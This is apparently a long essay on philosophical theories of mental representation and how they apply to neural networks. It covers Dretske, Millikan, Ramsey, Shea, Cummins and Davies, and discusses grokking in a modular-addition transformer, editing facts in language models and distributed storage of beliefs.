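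A beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of feeding time by diving needlessly, and ignoring a real predator does it as much harm as losing 100 units. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 100, so beavers do well to obey a signal that is wrong 19 times out of 20. Such a signal falls far short of Dretske's 1981 definition. The slap should still raise the probability of danger somewhat, or the beavers could dive at random, but what it means depends on what it is for. Millikan, like the philosopher Tyler Burge, rejects the idea that one can reduce representation to information.

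Scientists already reason this way about states that nobody notices. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Karen Neander points out that researchers often infer how normal vision works from what goes wrong after brain damage. To do that, they must assume that parts of the visual system have functions they can fail to perform, and that the states of those parts can be wrong.

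A state's function does not fully settle what the state represents. The optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known this for decades and still argue over whether the state is about food or about small moving objects. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small moving things usually were food, so natural selection favoured responding to both at once. If the state is about food, a frog that strikes at a dot on a screen has made a mistake, but if it is about small moving objects, the frog has seen correctly and just gets nothing to eat.

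Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object to any appeal to history. They argue that what happened to a frog's ancestors is outside the frog, so it can't be a present cause of the frog's behavior, and only an outside observer could know about it. A defender of functions can accept this and still say that content depends on history, just as whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, even though a ticket machine responds only to the paper and ink. But the comparison raises a problem for the defender, because it suggests that content, like the banknote's origin, makes no difference to what happens next.

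Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose a stricter test, on which a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system itself can find out when the state is wrong. Someone who takes white grains to be salt expects them to taste salty, and drops the idea if they taste sweet. A chick that avoids a banded twig and never touches one again has no chance to discover a mistake, so *S* may well fail this test.

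They also deny that a network which only passes signals forward has representations. A network trained to judge ages from photographs may be responding to wrinkles rather than age. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has registered the wrinkles correctly and, judged by what it responds to, made no mistake. This argument may not apply to a language model, which reads its own earlier output as it generates more and sometimes corrects it.

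Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions, as evolution and learning do for animals. They acknowledge the worry that training rewards a model for plausible or pleasing text, with no direct pressure to represent the world. The "spider" pattern from the experiment on Claude may have the function of helping to predict words, but that would not by itself show that its function is to indicate spiders.

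### Doing more than passing on a cause

William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that most theories of content don't explain what makes a physical state function *as* a representation inside a system. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) calls the need to explain this the job description challenge, and his opening chapter illustrates it with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and that dependence accounts for its content. But someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people use the needle to find direction, and so without knowing how it serves as a representation.

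Daniel Dennett pointed out that a representation seems to need a user who understands it, and that a user inside the head would need representations of its own, and so on without end. There is no such user in the brain, so a theorist has to describe how a representation is used without bringing in another mind. Ramsey thinks it is easy, in doing this, to end up describing something that is no longer a representation. Similarly, a biologist who called an organ a pump, but explained that all it does is absorb a chemical, would seem to be describing something more like a sponge.

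Ramsey thinks Millikan leaves too much unexplained, because she does not make clear what consuming a representation inside a brain involves. She even seems to allow that the adrenaline released by a threat is a kind of representation. Dretske does give a fully mechanical account, but Ramsey sees nothing representational in the mechanism he describes.

Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which a state counts as a representation because it responds reliably to a particular stimulus and affects what happens next. A gun's firing pin also does this, since it moves when someone pulls the trigger and its movement fires the round, but nobody needs to say that it represents the pulling of the trigger. Ramsey asks his readers to imagine a purely mechanical explanation of some mental ability, with no representations in it. The explanation would presumably involve inner states that respond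 to inputs and cause outputs, and under the receptor notion these would be representations. The claim that the mind has representations was supposed to be an interesting discovery, but it would then be impossible to deny. Ramsey would call *S* a relay.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reach a similar verdict about a row of dominoes. The fall of the second tile is a reliable sign that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. But we need only the second tile to explain why the third fell, so nothing is gained by saying that the second represents the first. As it stands, this argument would also rule out clear cases of representation. The needle on a fuel gauge clearly represents the fuel, even though the fuel affects a driver's decision to stop for petrol only through the needle. The dominoes lack any standard by which the second tile would be wrong if a draught, rather than the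 first tile, knocked it over.

Ramsey accepts some inner states as representations, chiefly those that serve as parts of a model. He imagines driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has rods sticking out at the sides, and when the wall pushes a rod in, the rod turns the steering wheel away from the wall. Another has a groove in the shape of the bend, and as a rudder slides along the groove, the front wheels turn with it. The rods are receptors, and we can describe everything they do as pushing and turning. But the groove works as a map, and we can't explain how the car gets round without mentioning that the groove has the same shape as the road. According to *Representation Reconsidered* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treating such states as representations explains how a system solves its problem.

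Defenders of Dretske can reply that the chick recruited *S* because of what *S* indicates, whereas the firing pin has no such history. This reply is weaker than it seems, since a gunsmith also fits the pin because it moves when the trigger does. A better reply is that receptors and maps are not so different. The needle of a fuel gauge responds to the fuel as a receptor would, but its positions are also ordered in the same way as the fuel levels, so it is a very simple model of the tank. Many brain states vary by degrees too. If structural resemblance makes a state a representation, many receptors qualify, and only those that merely switch on and off are clearly excluded.

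*Representation Re-construed* defends the view that receptors are representations, but only in some systems. It argues that scientists don't say firing pins represent triggers because they ascribe natural representations only to systems they think of as organisms. *S* would then qualify because it is in a chick. The proposal fits what scientists say, but whether a state in a language model represents anything would depend on whether we think of the model as something like an organism.

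Orders and intentions raise a further problem, since they direct behaviour rather than describe the world. Ward (2026), who is not the James Ward of tied ideas, argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. Ach's hypnotised subject subtracted one number from another without knowing why. Whatever the instruction left in him produced different answers depending on the digits on the card, whereas *S* produces only one movement. On Ward's test, then, the subject's hidden state has a stronger claim to be a representation than the chick's.

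In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak explains that Ramsey expects cognitive science to continue much as before under his proposal, with "causal relay" or "disposition" replacing "representation". This leaves open whether anything would be lost by giving up the term.

### Does content explain anything?

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the British philosopher Nicholas Shea sets consciousness aside and starts with states that people rarely notice. For example, someone walking along a busy street adjusts each step to the path and the people ahead without thinking about it. Shea says this involves representations because the walker's brain works out what to do by going through a series of states that are about the world.

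His account begins with what a system achieves. Roughly, an outcome is one of the system's *task functions* if the system produces it across a range of inputs and circumstances and something has stabilised this ability. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the ability's contribution to the organism's own survival. A state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves the outcome.

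In the simplest cases the relation is a correlation. Suppose that the chick reliably avoids bitter food because of its bad experience. *S* correlates both with black and yellow bands and with bitterness. The correlation with bands helps the chick only because banded things tend to be bitter, while the correlation with bitterness helps it directly. Shea's approach therefore favours a content such as "bitter thing here". This content also explains why the chick sometimes goes hungry after refusing a harmless banded caterpillar, since *S* wrongly represented the caterpillar as bitter. Describing the same events as a chain of nerve impulses would explain why the beak stayed shut, but not why keeping it shut usually benefits the chick.

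Other systems rely on a match between the structure of their internal states and the structure of something in the world. A rat's hippocampus, a part of its brain, contains many "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, so they can fire in the order of a route while the rat is standing still, and the rat can use these sequences to choose where to go. The relations between the cells match the relations between the places, which helps explain how the rat finds its way.

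On Shea's account, a correspondence between a system's internal states and the world gives those states content only if the system uses it. Without this requirement, correspondences would be too easy to find. A rat's place cells differ in age, for example, and someone could pair them with places so that older cells corresponded to places further north. The rat's brain makes no use of the cells' ages, so this correspondence gives them no content. The requirement matters for neural networks too, because a researcher who searches through thousands of activations will find some that match almost any pattern by chance.

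The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that even this gives content a real explanatory role. She accepts that inner structures have causal roles and that scientists can say what mathematical function they compute, and she regards that account as the theory proper. She treats statements about what the structures represent as a *gloss*, which connects the theory to the question the scientist wanted to answer. On her view, a vision researcher may say that *S* represents bands and a diet researcher may say that it represents bad food without either overlooking a fact about the chick.

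Egan argues that Shea can arrive at a single content only by relying on such practical interests. For instance, how we describe the chick's task affects which correlation most directly explains its success. If Egan is right, Shea's account does not reduce content to facts independent of the investigator, which a naturalistic theory was meant to do. Egan does not think this matters much, because the explanation works without content and the gloss is still a helpful guide.

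The experiment that exchanged "spider" for "ant" can be interpreted as introducing a false premise or merely a different cause. On this view, the two interpretations are different glosses on the same computation. Shea can answer that the correlations are real regardless of anyone's interests, and that behaviour would be much harder to understand without them. Egan can accept both points. They still disagree about whether these facts determine one correct content or leave several equally good ones.

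### Three levels and four tests

Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels by what each is good for. They insist that the higher levels are no more correct than the lower ones.

Level 1 requires only that a state carry information. Level 2 also requires that the information be *usable*, meaning that it bears on the system's goals and has a format from which some later process could extract it. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must do much more processing before simple operations can extract it. Similarly, an encrypted file is usable only by someone who has the key. Level 2 allows for error because it includes a task. A brain region that responds to faces may also respond to an electric socket. If its task is to find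 people, it has misrepresented the socket, whereas at Level 1 we could just say that it represents faces or sockets.

At Level 3 the system must use the state, which means the state must affect later processing or behaviour. Someone who judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting may have many states that carry information about the motion, but only those that affect the judgement count. This gives a different account of the prism glasses, in which the information about where an object is may be intact and usable, and the mistake lies in how the brain uses it to guide the hand. For Baker and colleagues, the user is whatever process takes in the state and performs the task, so use does not require a little person in the head.

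Level 3 also leaves things out. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase only by its sound can't use it in conversation until they learn the language. Until then, the stored phrase counts as a representation at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Baker and colleagues presented a poster about the levels at a 2024 conference and asked visitors which level they thought at and which they published at. Some said they published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody said they published at a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a paper's evidence may support a weaker sense of "representation" than its authors have in mind.

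The theories come down to four tests, which *S* passes with varying success.

| Test | Who relies on it | Does *S* pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Baker and colleagues' Level 1; Dretske | Yes, 0.53 bits in the example |
| Is used downstream | Baker and colleagues' Level 3; Dretske, Millikan and Shea; Ramsey, who thinks it is not enough | Yes, it stops the peck |
| Can be wrong | Dretske, Millikan and Shea; Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, who add that the system must be able to detect the error | Yes, if learning gave it a function; doubtful on the stricter version |
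| Explains success and failure | Shea; Ramsey, mainly for states that belong to a model | Yes for Shea, no for Ramsey; for Egan, only as a gloss |

None of the four depends on whether a state is a discrete item. *S* would get the same results if it were spread over thousands of neurons that also do other things. James Ward would add discreteness as a requirement, since he kept the word "representation" for ideas that can occur by themselves. Fodor would add a similar requirement, because he thought that thinking operates on symbols that combine like words in a sentence. Ramsey also doesn't count information as a representation if it is spread through the whole design of a system, with no separate structure for each item.

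The tests also don't require that a system be able to report its states. Philosophers who hold that representation depends on conscious experience are the most likely to add this requirement, or one close to it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention their view and set it aside. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require that a system be able to discover its own mistakes, but an animal could do that without being able to describe them. Researchers who study blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see, speak of unconscious visual representations.

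## Can a system act on information that no state in it carries?

The chick's state *S* exists, so we can ask whether it represents anything. But some information seems to guide a system even though nothing in the system has it as content. The best-known example comes from Daniel Dennett, who heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

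The chess example is puzzling only if the system never constructs the goal of deploying its queen. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first sets aside a version in which it does. The program might contain a general rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running program will often construct the goal "deploy the queen". Nobody would find that goal by reading the program, but it would be tokened during play and would explain the queen's moves in the ordinary way.

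### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. According to Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, Dennett held that a system represents something explicitly if the right part of it contains a physical object, such as a string of symbols, that has a meaning and that some mechanism can read. A system represents implicitly whatever its explicit representations logically imply. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. That person implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. (Stout's implicit ideas are different, since they are experiences that a person actually has.)

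Chandler doubts that an implicit representation explains any behaviour before someone derives it. In one of Dennett's examples, four people have different explicit information about a murder in Trafalgar Square but would give the same answer to a question about it. Chandler replies that they would agree because each can derive the answer when asked, and by then it is explicit.

Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. It has no stored rules of arithmetic and no table of sums, whose entries would also be explicit representations. Instead, its engineers arranged the circuits so that the answers come out right. Dennett admitted that he had given the word "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition".

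Spitzer argues that a calculator's circuits represent how to do arithmetic. She uses Dretske's conditions that a representation must carry information and have the function of carrying it. A swimmer who learns a flip-turn gains information about how to do one, and she says the calculator's circuits contain information about how to add in the same sense. The calculator's designers gave the circuits the function of carrying that information.

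The calculator's circuitry has a function, but it is less clear that it carries information. Spitzer relies on an everyday sense of "information", which she concedes is vague. The statistical sense would not help her, because 2 + 2 equals 4 whatever happens, so nothing in a calculator can be statistically dependent on it. If a damaged calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, the 5 is a mistake, but we can say that the circuit malfunctioned, as a kidney might, without saying that the circuit was mistaken about arithmetic.

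Fodor raised a related worry about planets, which conform to Kepler's laws. If conforming to a rule were enough to represent it, planets would represent those laws. Chandler answers that a planet's motion has no function, whereas a calculator is supposed to give correct sums. He proposes that an organism tacitly believes that the conditions its traits need to work are in place, provided that nothing in the organism checks for them. This excludes planets, but it seems too generous for an account of belief. A fish would tacitly believe that water contains oxygen, because its gills work only if it does.

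### Order, surroundings and rules

Cummins describes several ways a chess program could favour early queen moves without representing that policy. One depends on the order of the program's steps. For example, he imagines a program for finding electrical faults that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitor check, it proceeds on the basis that the supply is sound, although its memory may contain no record of this. Cummins calls this information control-implicit.

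A chess program might consider its pieces from least to most valuable, moving on to the next only if it hasn't found an acceptable move. Suppose its standard for an acceptable move favours aggression, because its designer had the middle and end of the game in mind. Few moves meet this standard early in the game, so the program soon works its way up to the queen.

A state of the system does carry control-implicit information. Suppose a program tests a power supply and moves on to the capacitors only if the supply passes. Having reached the capacitor step is a state of the running program, and Cummins notes that this state carries, in Dretske's sense, the information that the supply is sound. If a faulty meter reads a dead supply as sound, the program will still move on to the capacitors, and its later steps will rest on a false assumption. But the program has no separate item with the content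 that the supply is sound, which it could consult later or use for some other purpose.

Information can also depend on a system's surroundings, and Cummins calls such information domain-implicit. His example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." Anyone who follows them from the right starting point will reach the house, but they do not specify its location. Someone with two sets of such directions could not tell whether both led to the same place without following them, on the ground or on a map. Directions can also be wrong, since a visitor may follow them correctly and end up somewhere else. Directions that worked yesterday may fail today because the neighbour has parked in a different spot.

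In the chess version, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until the program can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins says the goal of bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's, although the flaw is in the program.

The most important case for neural networks is a system that executes a rule without representing it. Suppose one repair program has the fact "an unplugged appliance won't start" in its memory, and infers from it that it should check the plug when an appliance won't start. Another simply executes the instruction "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug", much as an experienced repairer does without thinking. Both check the plug, but the first program could also use its fact in other ways. If the appliance were running, for example, it could infer that someone had plugged it in, which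 the second program couldn't infer from its instruction.

A chess program might execute the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program would therefore believe that it should deploy the queen early. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning, and evidence can count for or against it. The program's representations of where the pieces are come close to meeting both conditions, but the instruction meets neither. Cummins says that the program itself represents the instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch".

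The instruction is written in a file on the computer's disk, but Cummins argues that the interpreter, the software that runs the chess program, reads this file, and the chess program does not. If engineers built the same program directly into a circuit, it would play the same chess without the instruction being written anywhere. He still thinks executed rules are essential to explaining behaviour, because what a system represents can affect its behaviour only through the rules it executes.

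The comparison with a rubber band may be unfair, since the chess program's instruction connects a representation of the game with a choice of move, whereas a rubber band has no representations to connect. Dretske's account, as Chandler describes it, gives weight to this difference. A hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. Dretske finds internal states for the rat's perception of the light and its desire for food, but none for the belief that pressing the lever will bring food. He calls this belief tacit and allows tacit beliefs only where they connect states that have content of their own. This condition excludes rubber bands and planets but admits the chess instruction. Cummins and Dretske therefore agree that no state carries the rule but disagree about whether to call it a belief.

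### Is tacit knowledge only a disposition?

Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, rejects both the receptor notion and the tacit notion of representation. He describes the tacit notion as the idea that a system's dispositions are closely linked to what it supposedly represents tacitly. He says this idea has become more important with connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units. On his view, a calculator is disposed to give correct sums, and calling this disposition a representation of arithmetic explains nothing further.

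The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, although they cannot state its rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that many different sets of rules fit the same sentences, and asked what could make one set, rather than another, the one that guides the speaker. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies defended a notion of tacit knowledge that involves more than a disposition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) presents this notion as an answer to Quine's question.

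Davies answers this by looking at the causes of the behaviour. Budding illustrates the approach with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might have one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. Both designs could give exactly the same answers. But if a researcher alters the mechanism behind one of ten sentences about the Eiffel Tower, only that answer changes in the network that memorised them separately, while all ten change in the network with the shared mechanism. Only the network with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

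Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences about landmarks do. Transitions that follow the same pattern of meaning must have a common cause, a condition he called *causal systematicity*. The inputs to those transitions must also share some physical property that engages this cause.

This partly answers Ramsey, because two systems with the same dispositions can differ in their tacit knowledge, and an experiment can reveal the difference. But a common cause may not represent anything. When a typist holds down the shift key, a single mechanism is responsible for all the capitals that follow, and jamming it affects them all. Few people would say the typewriter represents the relation between small letters and capitals. Davies identifies a fact about how a system is organised that may be worth naming, but he does not show that the common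 cause represents the pattern it produces. Budding follows Davies and does not require the common cause itself to have a meaning.

She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word. Speakers may follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and they use the rule mainly to form sentences, whereas a belief can bear on almost any subject. Cummins denied that executed rules function even as tacit knowledge.

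### A network that adds

In a small enough network, researchers can check which parts of a computation appear in the activations and which are only executed. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer of attention and one of 512 neurons, and it trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement called "grokking".

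By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. It turns each number *n* into the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ*n*, where

*w*ₖ = 360° × *k* / 113

and *k* sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network mainly used five values of *k*, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 14, each step is about 44.6°, so 100 ends up at 140.2° after twelve full turns have dropped out, and 50 ends up at 70.1° after six.

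The network then has to combine the two angles, which it does by means of identities from school trigonometry. One of them is

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 100 and 50 this gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every answer *c* by the cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is greatest when *c* is correct. Here the correct answer is 37, which also lies at 210.3°, so the difference between the angles is zero and its cosine is 1.

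A single value of *k* would leave the answer uncertain. With *k* = 14, the wrong answer 45 lies about 3° from the right answer, 37, and scores 0.998, but with *k* = 35 it lies almost opposite and scores −0.99. Adding the scores for all five values of *k* with equal weight would give 37 a total of 5 and 45 a total of about 1.4.

The network has states that carry the sines and cosines. For each of the five values of *k*, Nanda and colleagues found one direction in the neurons' activations that tracks the cosine of the summed angle and another that tracks its sine. These functions accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation along the ten directions. When they removed everything except these directions, the network's already tiny error fell by half. When they removed the ten directions instead, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

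With the trigonometric identity, by contrast, the output depends on the sine and cosine of this particular sum, and the analysis needs no further activation that stands for the general rule connecting sums with products. The weights produce the transition, much as the chess program's instruction brings out the queen. This is the section's clearest case of a system acting on information that none of its activations carries as content.

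Gładziejewski, in *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, describes a similar combination in theories of the brain. On these theories, the brain has separate states for its hypotheses about the world, and it adjusts them to reduce the difference between the input it predicts and the input it gets. If the predicted value is 10, the sensory input is 14, and both are equally reliable, adjusting the estimate until its errors relative to the two values balance gives 12. Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives the same result in a simple case of this kind. The estimate is explicit, but no state needs to contain Bayes' rule. Gładziejewski thinks that other "predictions", unlike this estimate, are themselves implicit, because they consist only of biases in visual processing that are tuned to common patterns in natural scenes.

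### A list turns into a rule

The adding network also shows that Davies's distinction applies to a real system. At first the network memorised the training pairs. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, its errors on both training and unseen pairs hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at its performance would have concluded it was learning nothing.

Nanda and colleagues tested how the network produced its answers by deleting the five key frequencies from its output. This should damage answers computed with angles but not memorised ones, which don't rely on those frequencies in particular. Over those 8,000 passes, the deletion did more and more damage to performance on the training pairs. The network was starting to use a shared mechanism to produce answers it had previously produced from something like a list. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose only later, as training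 removed what was left of the memorised solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) distinguishes the same two mechanisms and hypothesises that no others matter much to the network's performance on this task.

Finding a shared mechanism doesn't fully determine which rule it follows. For *k* = 14, the network multiplies the product of the cosines by about 44.6 and the product of the sines by about 43.6, although the identity requires the two numbers to be equal. The network could therefore be described as executing the identity slightly inaccurately or a slightly different rule perfectly. Chandler discusses the same problem for a network trained on Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. He attributes the law itself to the network, rather than the network's approximation of it, because the network's function is to give outputs that obey the law. If he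 is right, even an executed rule sets a standard that the system can fail to meet, but that standard comes from the system's task and cannot be found by inspecting the weights alone.

The content attributed to a network also depends on the level of description. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the adding network as representing numbers as rotations and composing them using sines and cosines. "Compose the rotations" and "apply the trigonometric identities" describe the same operations, and the experiments don't favour either as the content of what the network tacitly knows.

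Later studies confirmed the basic finding but also complicated it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113 and extended the approach to other mathematical operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions, but it also reports earlier findings that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. Simple one-layer networks without attention used half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for modulo 113, while transformers used far fewer. Correct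 addition is therefore poor evidence that a network uses any particular rule, as Quine's argument would lead us to expect.

### Editing facts

Language models are far larger than the adding network, and no one has analyzed their weights in the same detail. Davies thought that networks of the kind available in 1990 could not have tacit knowledge, because they failed his third condition. Such a network's activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share.

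Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that similar inputs have activations that are close together and that the network therefore processes them in the same way. She credits this mostly to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector at the start and gives similar words similar vectors. But this layer gives "Tower" the same vector in "Eiffel Tower" and "Tower of London", so later layers have to combine the words before a network can group sentences about the same landmark. The weaker condition is reasonable, but whether a language model meets it depends on what those later layers do.

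Budding's main evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored them bit by bit until it did. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain middle layers. Meng's group suggested that these layers work as a memory, in which a vector for the subject (the *key*) retrieves a vector for what the model has learned about it (the *value*).

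They then edited the weights to give the key for the Eiffel Tower a new value. If *W* is the matrix of weights that turns a key *k* into a value *v*, the simplest edit that produces a new value *v*\* is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

where *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row, and a dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The effect on any other key *k*′ is to add the same change multiplied by (*k* · *k*′) / (*k* · *k*). A paraphrase with nearly the same key gives a ratio close to 1 and gets nearly the whole change. A key at right angles to *k* gives 0 and gets none. If the ratio is 0.2, a fifth of the change spills over.

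Meng's group used a more elaborate formula, but their results followed this pattern. Edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence of a common cause in Davies's sense. She warns that an edit may affect unrelated facts where a network uses the same parts for several purposes.

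The formula gives the edited key its new value whatever *W* contained beforehand. An edit could therefore generalise well in a layer that had never held the fact, provided that sentences about the tower produce similar keys there. Budding cites a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that edits to other layers worked about as well as edits to the layers that causal tracing had picked out. So the success of an edit is good evidence that the model processes different sentences about the tower in a similar way, but much weaker evidence that the edited weights originally stored the tower's location. The fact might be spread over several layers, or several layers might each hold a version of it.

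Success with paraphrases is also an undemanding test of whether the model has acquired anything like a belief. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin would add it to a list of Berlin's sights and stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. The Brandenburg Gate example goes somewhat beyond paraphrase, but it is only one example, and an edit that changed only the link from "Eiffel Tower" to "Berlin" could produce it. Budding notes that the model in these experiments, GPT-J, was an early one. She expects newer models to have tacit knowledge too because they perform better, but as the adding network shows, performance alone is poor evidence of how a system produces it.

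### What it can mean to say that weights represent a fact

The weights may seem more likely to represent facts than rules such as the trigonometric identity. If some layers are a key-value memory, they come close to meeting Dennett's definition of explicit representation, since they contain a physical structure that the network can read. Chandler reports that many people want to exclude connection weights from that definition because they think information in the weights cannot take part in further reasoning. That objection is weaker if the network can retrieve a value and use it in a later step.

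But the network usually retrieves less than the whole fact. When Claude answered "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs, its activations included a pattern for "spider" and later one for the answer. The experiment gave no evidence of a state representing that spiders have eight legs. The weights produced the second pattern from the first, so the model may have executed the fact the way the adding network executes its identity.

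This changes if the model writes "Spiders have eight legs" before it answers. The sentence is then part of its input, where the model can use it as a premise and a user can dispute it. The user's objection may change what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the weights. By Cummins's conditions, the written sentence is therefore a better candidate for a belief of the model's than anything in its weights.

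The statement "the weights represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is most defensible as a claim about causes. On this reading, some structure in the weights makes many different mentions of the tower lead to states and words about Paris, and changing this structure would change all those results together while leaving answers about other landmarks alone. The structure need not be in one place, and the claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree. If an edit makes the network associate the tower with Berlin, we can call the stored association false, because the network's task sets a standard for its answers. If a network has memorised a separate answer to every question about the tower, its answers are consistent with the fact, but no part of its weights represents the fact even in this weaker sense.

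## Does a representation need a part of the system to itself?

The structure that leads a language model from the Eiffel Tower to Paris may extend over several layers, and the same weights also serve other facts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a mind which stored its information in this way would have no beliefs at all. They did not claim that human memory works like this. Their thesis was that if the best theory of memory turns out to be a network of a certain kind, beliefs will go the way of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. (Ramsey later set theories of representation the job description challenge.)

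### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

The argument begins with the beliefs we ordinarily cite to explain what people do. We treat these beliefs as functionally discrete states that have content and cause behaviour. They are functionally discrete in that a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, and one belief can have an effect while another stays idle. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. When he does, we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

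In many older models of memory, each representation has a part of the system to itself. In a semantic network, for example, every proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing any other proposition, and can check whether a particular search reached it.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network without such nodes. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was coded as 16 digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It then accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", though it had been trained on neither.

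If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases (constants that it adds at the hidden and output units). The codes make it hard for these 73 numbers to divide neatly among the propositions, as six of the 16 show:

| | scales (00110000) | fins (00001100) | legs (00111100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have… | false | false | true |
| Fish have… | true | true | false |

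The code for "legs" combines the codes for "scales" and "fins". In a network without hidden units, each digit would add a fixed amount to the output. For dogs, the digits for "scales" or "fins" alone must give a low output, but the two sets together must give a high one, so each set must push the output up. For fish, either set alone must give a high output and the two together a low one, so each set must push the output down. No fixed amounts can do both, so the hidden units have to make the effect of a digit depend on the subject. The same four units have to do this for all 16 propositions.

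Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and no part of B stood out as the addition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "fish have eggs" played a role in a particular answer.

Networks that start from different random weights can end up with very different weights even when they learn the same propositions, so widespread differences between A and B don't show that the seventeenth proposition is spread through B. A better test would be to teach Network A the extra proposition and see which of its other answers changed.

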